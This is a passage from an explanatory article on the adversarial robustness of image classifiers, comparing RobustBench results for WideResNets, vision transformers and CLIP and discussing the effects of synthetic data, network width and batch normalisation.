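In the same paper, a slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10 reached 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy without extra images, so most of the robustness is available from the ordinary training set. The synthetic images appear to add about ten percentage points of robust accuracy and nearly seven of clean accuracy. But the leaderboard has no WideResNet trained in the standard way on those 20 million images, so we can't tell from it what effect the images would have on their own.

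The architecture doesn't guarantee robustness either. Three other WideResNet-28-10s on the same leaderboard were trained to resist attacks, but their robust accuracies are 36.64%, 29.35% and 0.00%. The last has a clean accuracy of 91.03%, almost four points below the standard network's, and no measured robustness at this radius.

The best entry, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under attacks adapted to the modification, so RobustBench ranks that version second. The best robust accuracy in late 2020 was 65.87%, so researchers closed less than a quarter of the gap to 100% over the next five and a half years. However, 100% may be unattainable because some attacked images may no longer show their original class. As of April 2026,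 the leaderboard had no entries newer than 2024, which may reflect fewer submissions as much as slower progress.

Robustness under L2 no longer requires a large loss of clean accuracy. The May 2026 tables include a WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% robust accuracy at radius 0.5. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of RobustBench's standard network, but below the 96.0% that Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported for standard training. The network comes from a paper on training with images from diffusion models, so better data may have made up the loss. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a standard network's accuracy depends on fragile features that no robust network could replace.

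### Width, depth and batch normalisation

Some papers on the leaderboard apply one training method to networks of several sizes, which gives a rough measure of the effect of size. Three of them double the width (the number of channels) and keep the depth at 34 layers, which gives the network about four times as many weights.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-34-10 | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-34-20 | Change in clean accuracy |
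|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable boundary guided adversarial training | 52.86% | 53.57% | +0.48 points |
| Low temperature distillation | 56.94% | 57.71% | +0.82 points |
| Data filtering | 57.30% | 58.09% | −0.44 points |

Robust accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.8 points in each case. Each figure comes from a single network, and a second training run might shift it by a similar amount, but all three pairs show the gain. Increasing depth and width together has a larger effect. With one method and a million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.73% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%. Adding 36 more layers, to make a WideResNet-106-16, raised this only to 64.58%.

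Wu and colleagues were more sceptical about width in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020). They argued that a wider network is more accurate on clean images but less stable under perturbation if the training settings stay the same, so training has to put more weight on robustness as width grows. Their WideResNet-34-15 reached 60.65%, the third-best score in late 2020. The gains in the table don't contradict their argument, since researchers may have tuned the settings for each size. The gains do suggest that width isn't a serious obstacle to robustness, though it isn't an easy way to get it either.

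Galloway and colleagues argued in 2019 that batch normalisation is a cause of adversarial vulnerability, and in 2021 Benz and colleagues linked this to a greater reliance on non-robust features. But after training, batch normalisation is a fixed rescaling, which doesn't prevent a network from representing a robust function, so any harm must come from its effect on the weights that training finds. The robust WideResNet-28-10s also use batch normalisation, so it can't be enough to cause a complete failure.

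Small perturbations also fool networks with a very different design from the WideResNet. Rony and colleagues attacked the small network mentioned above, a plain stack of convolutions with no batch normalisation or skip connections and a clean accuracy of 85.51%. Its median L2 distance under DDN was 0.132, compared with 0.137 for the standard WideResNet-28-10. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the medians were 0.145 for the small network and 0.127 for the WideResNet. The small network's errors on clean images may lower its median, and the two networks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one component. Still, with standard training, both networks were nearly the same distance from an error, while adversarial training made that distance more than six times as large for one of them.

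### Larger images, transformers and pretrained models

Standard training also fails on ImageNet with a different architecture. RobustBench's ImageNet baseline, a ResNet-50 with standard training, has a clean accuracy of 76.52% in the May 2026 tables and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 radius. ImageNet has over a million training photographs, many more than CIFAR-10, but standard training on them did not produce a robust model.

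Vision transformers now hold the top places in that table. The best, a large Swin transformer, has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%. All the transformers listed were trained for robustness, so the table doesn't show how a standard one would do, but it does allow a comparison between architectures with similar training. Among the entries from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), convolutional networks beat transformers of the same size class by 4.3 points for small models and 1.5 for medium ones. Among those from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), transformers lead by 0.3 points for medium models and 1.1 for large ones. These differences are small and don't consistently favor either architecture, whereas many of the robust networks beat the standard ResNet-50 by more than 50 points.

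Large pretrained models learn from far more varied data, often without fixed classes. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by choosing the closest match among descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fort that found CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

In their own experiments in 2026, Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and followed the gradient to produce images with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.6. Photographs that fit a simple description typically score about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. They could do this for a string of meaningless letters as easily as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the resulting images spread in about as many directions. Training on captions therefore did not stop CLIP from responding strongly to patterns that mean nothing to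 people. But the experiment does not measure robust accuracy for photographs at 4/255, because the images started as noise and the similarity threshold did not limit how far they moved.
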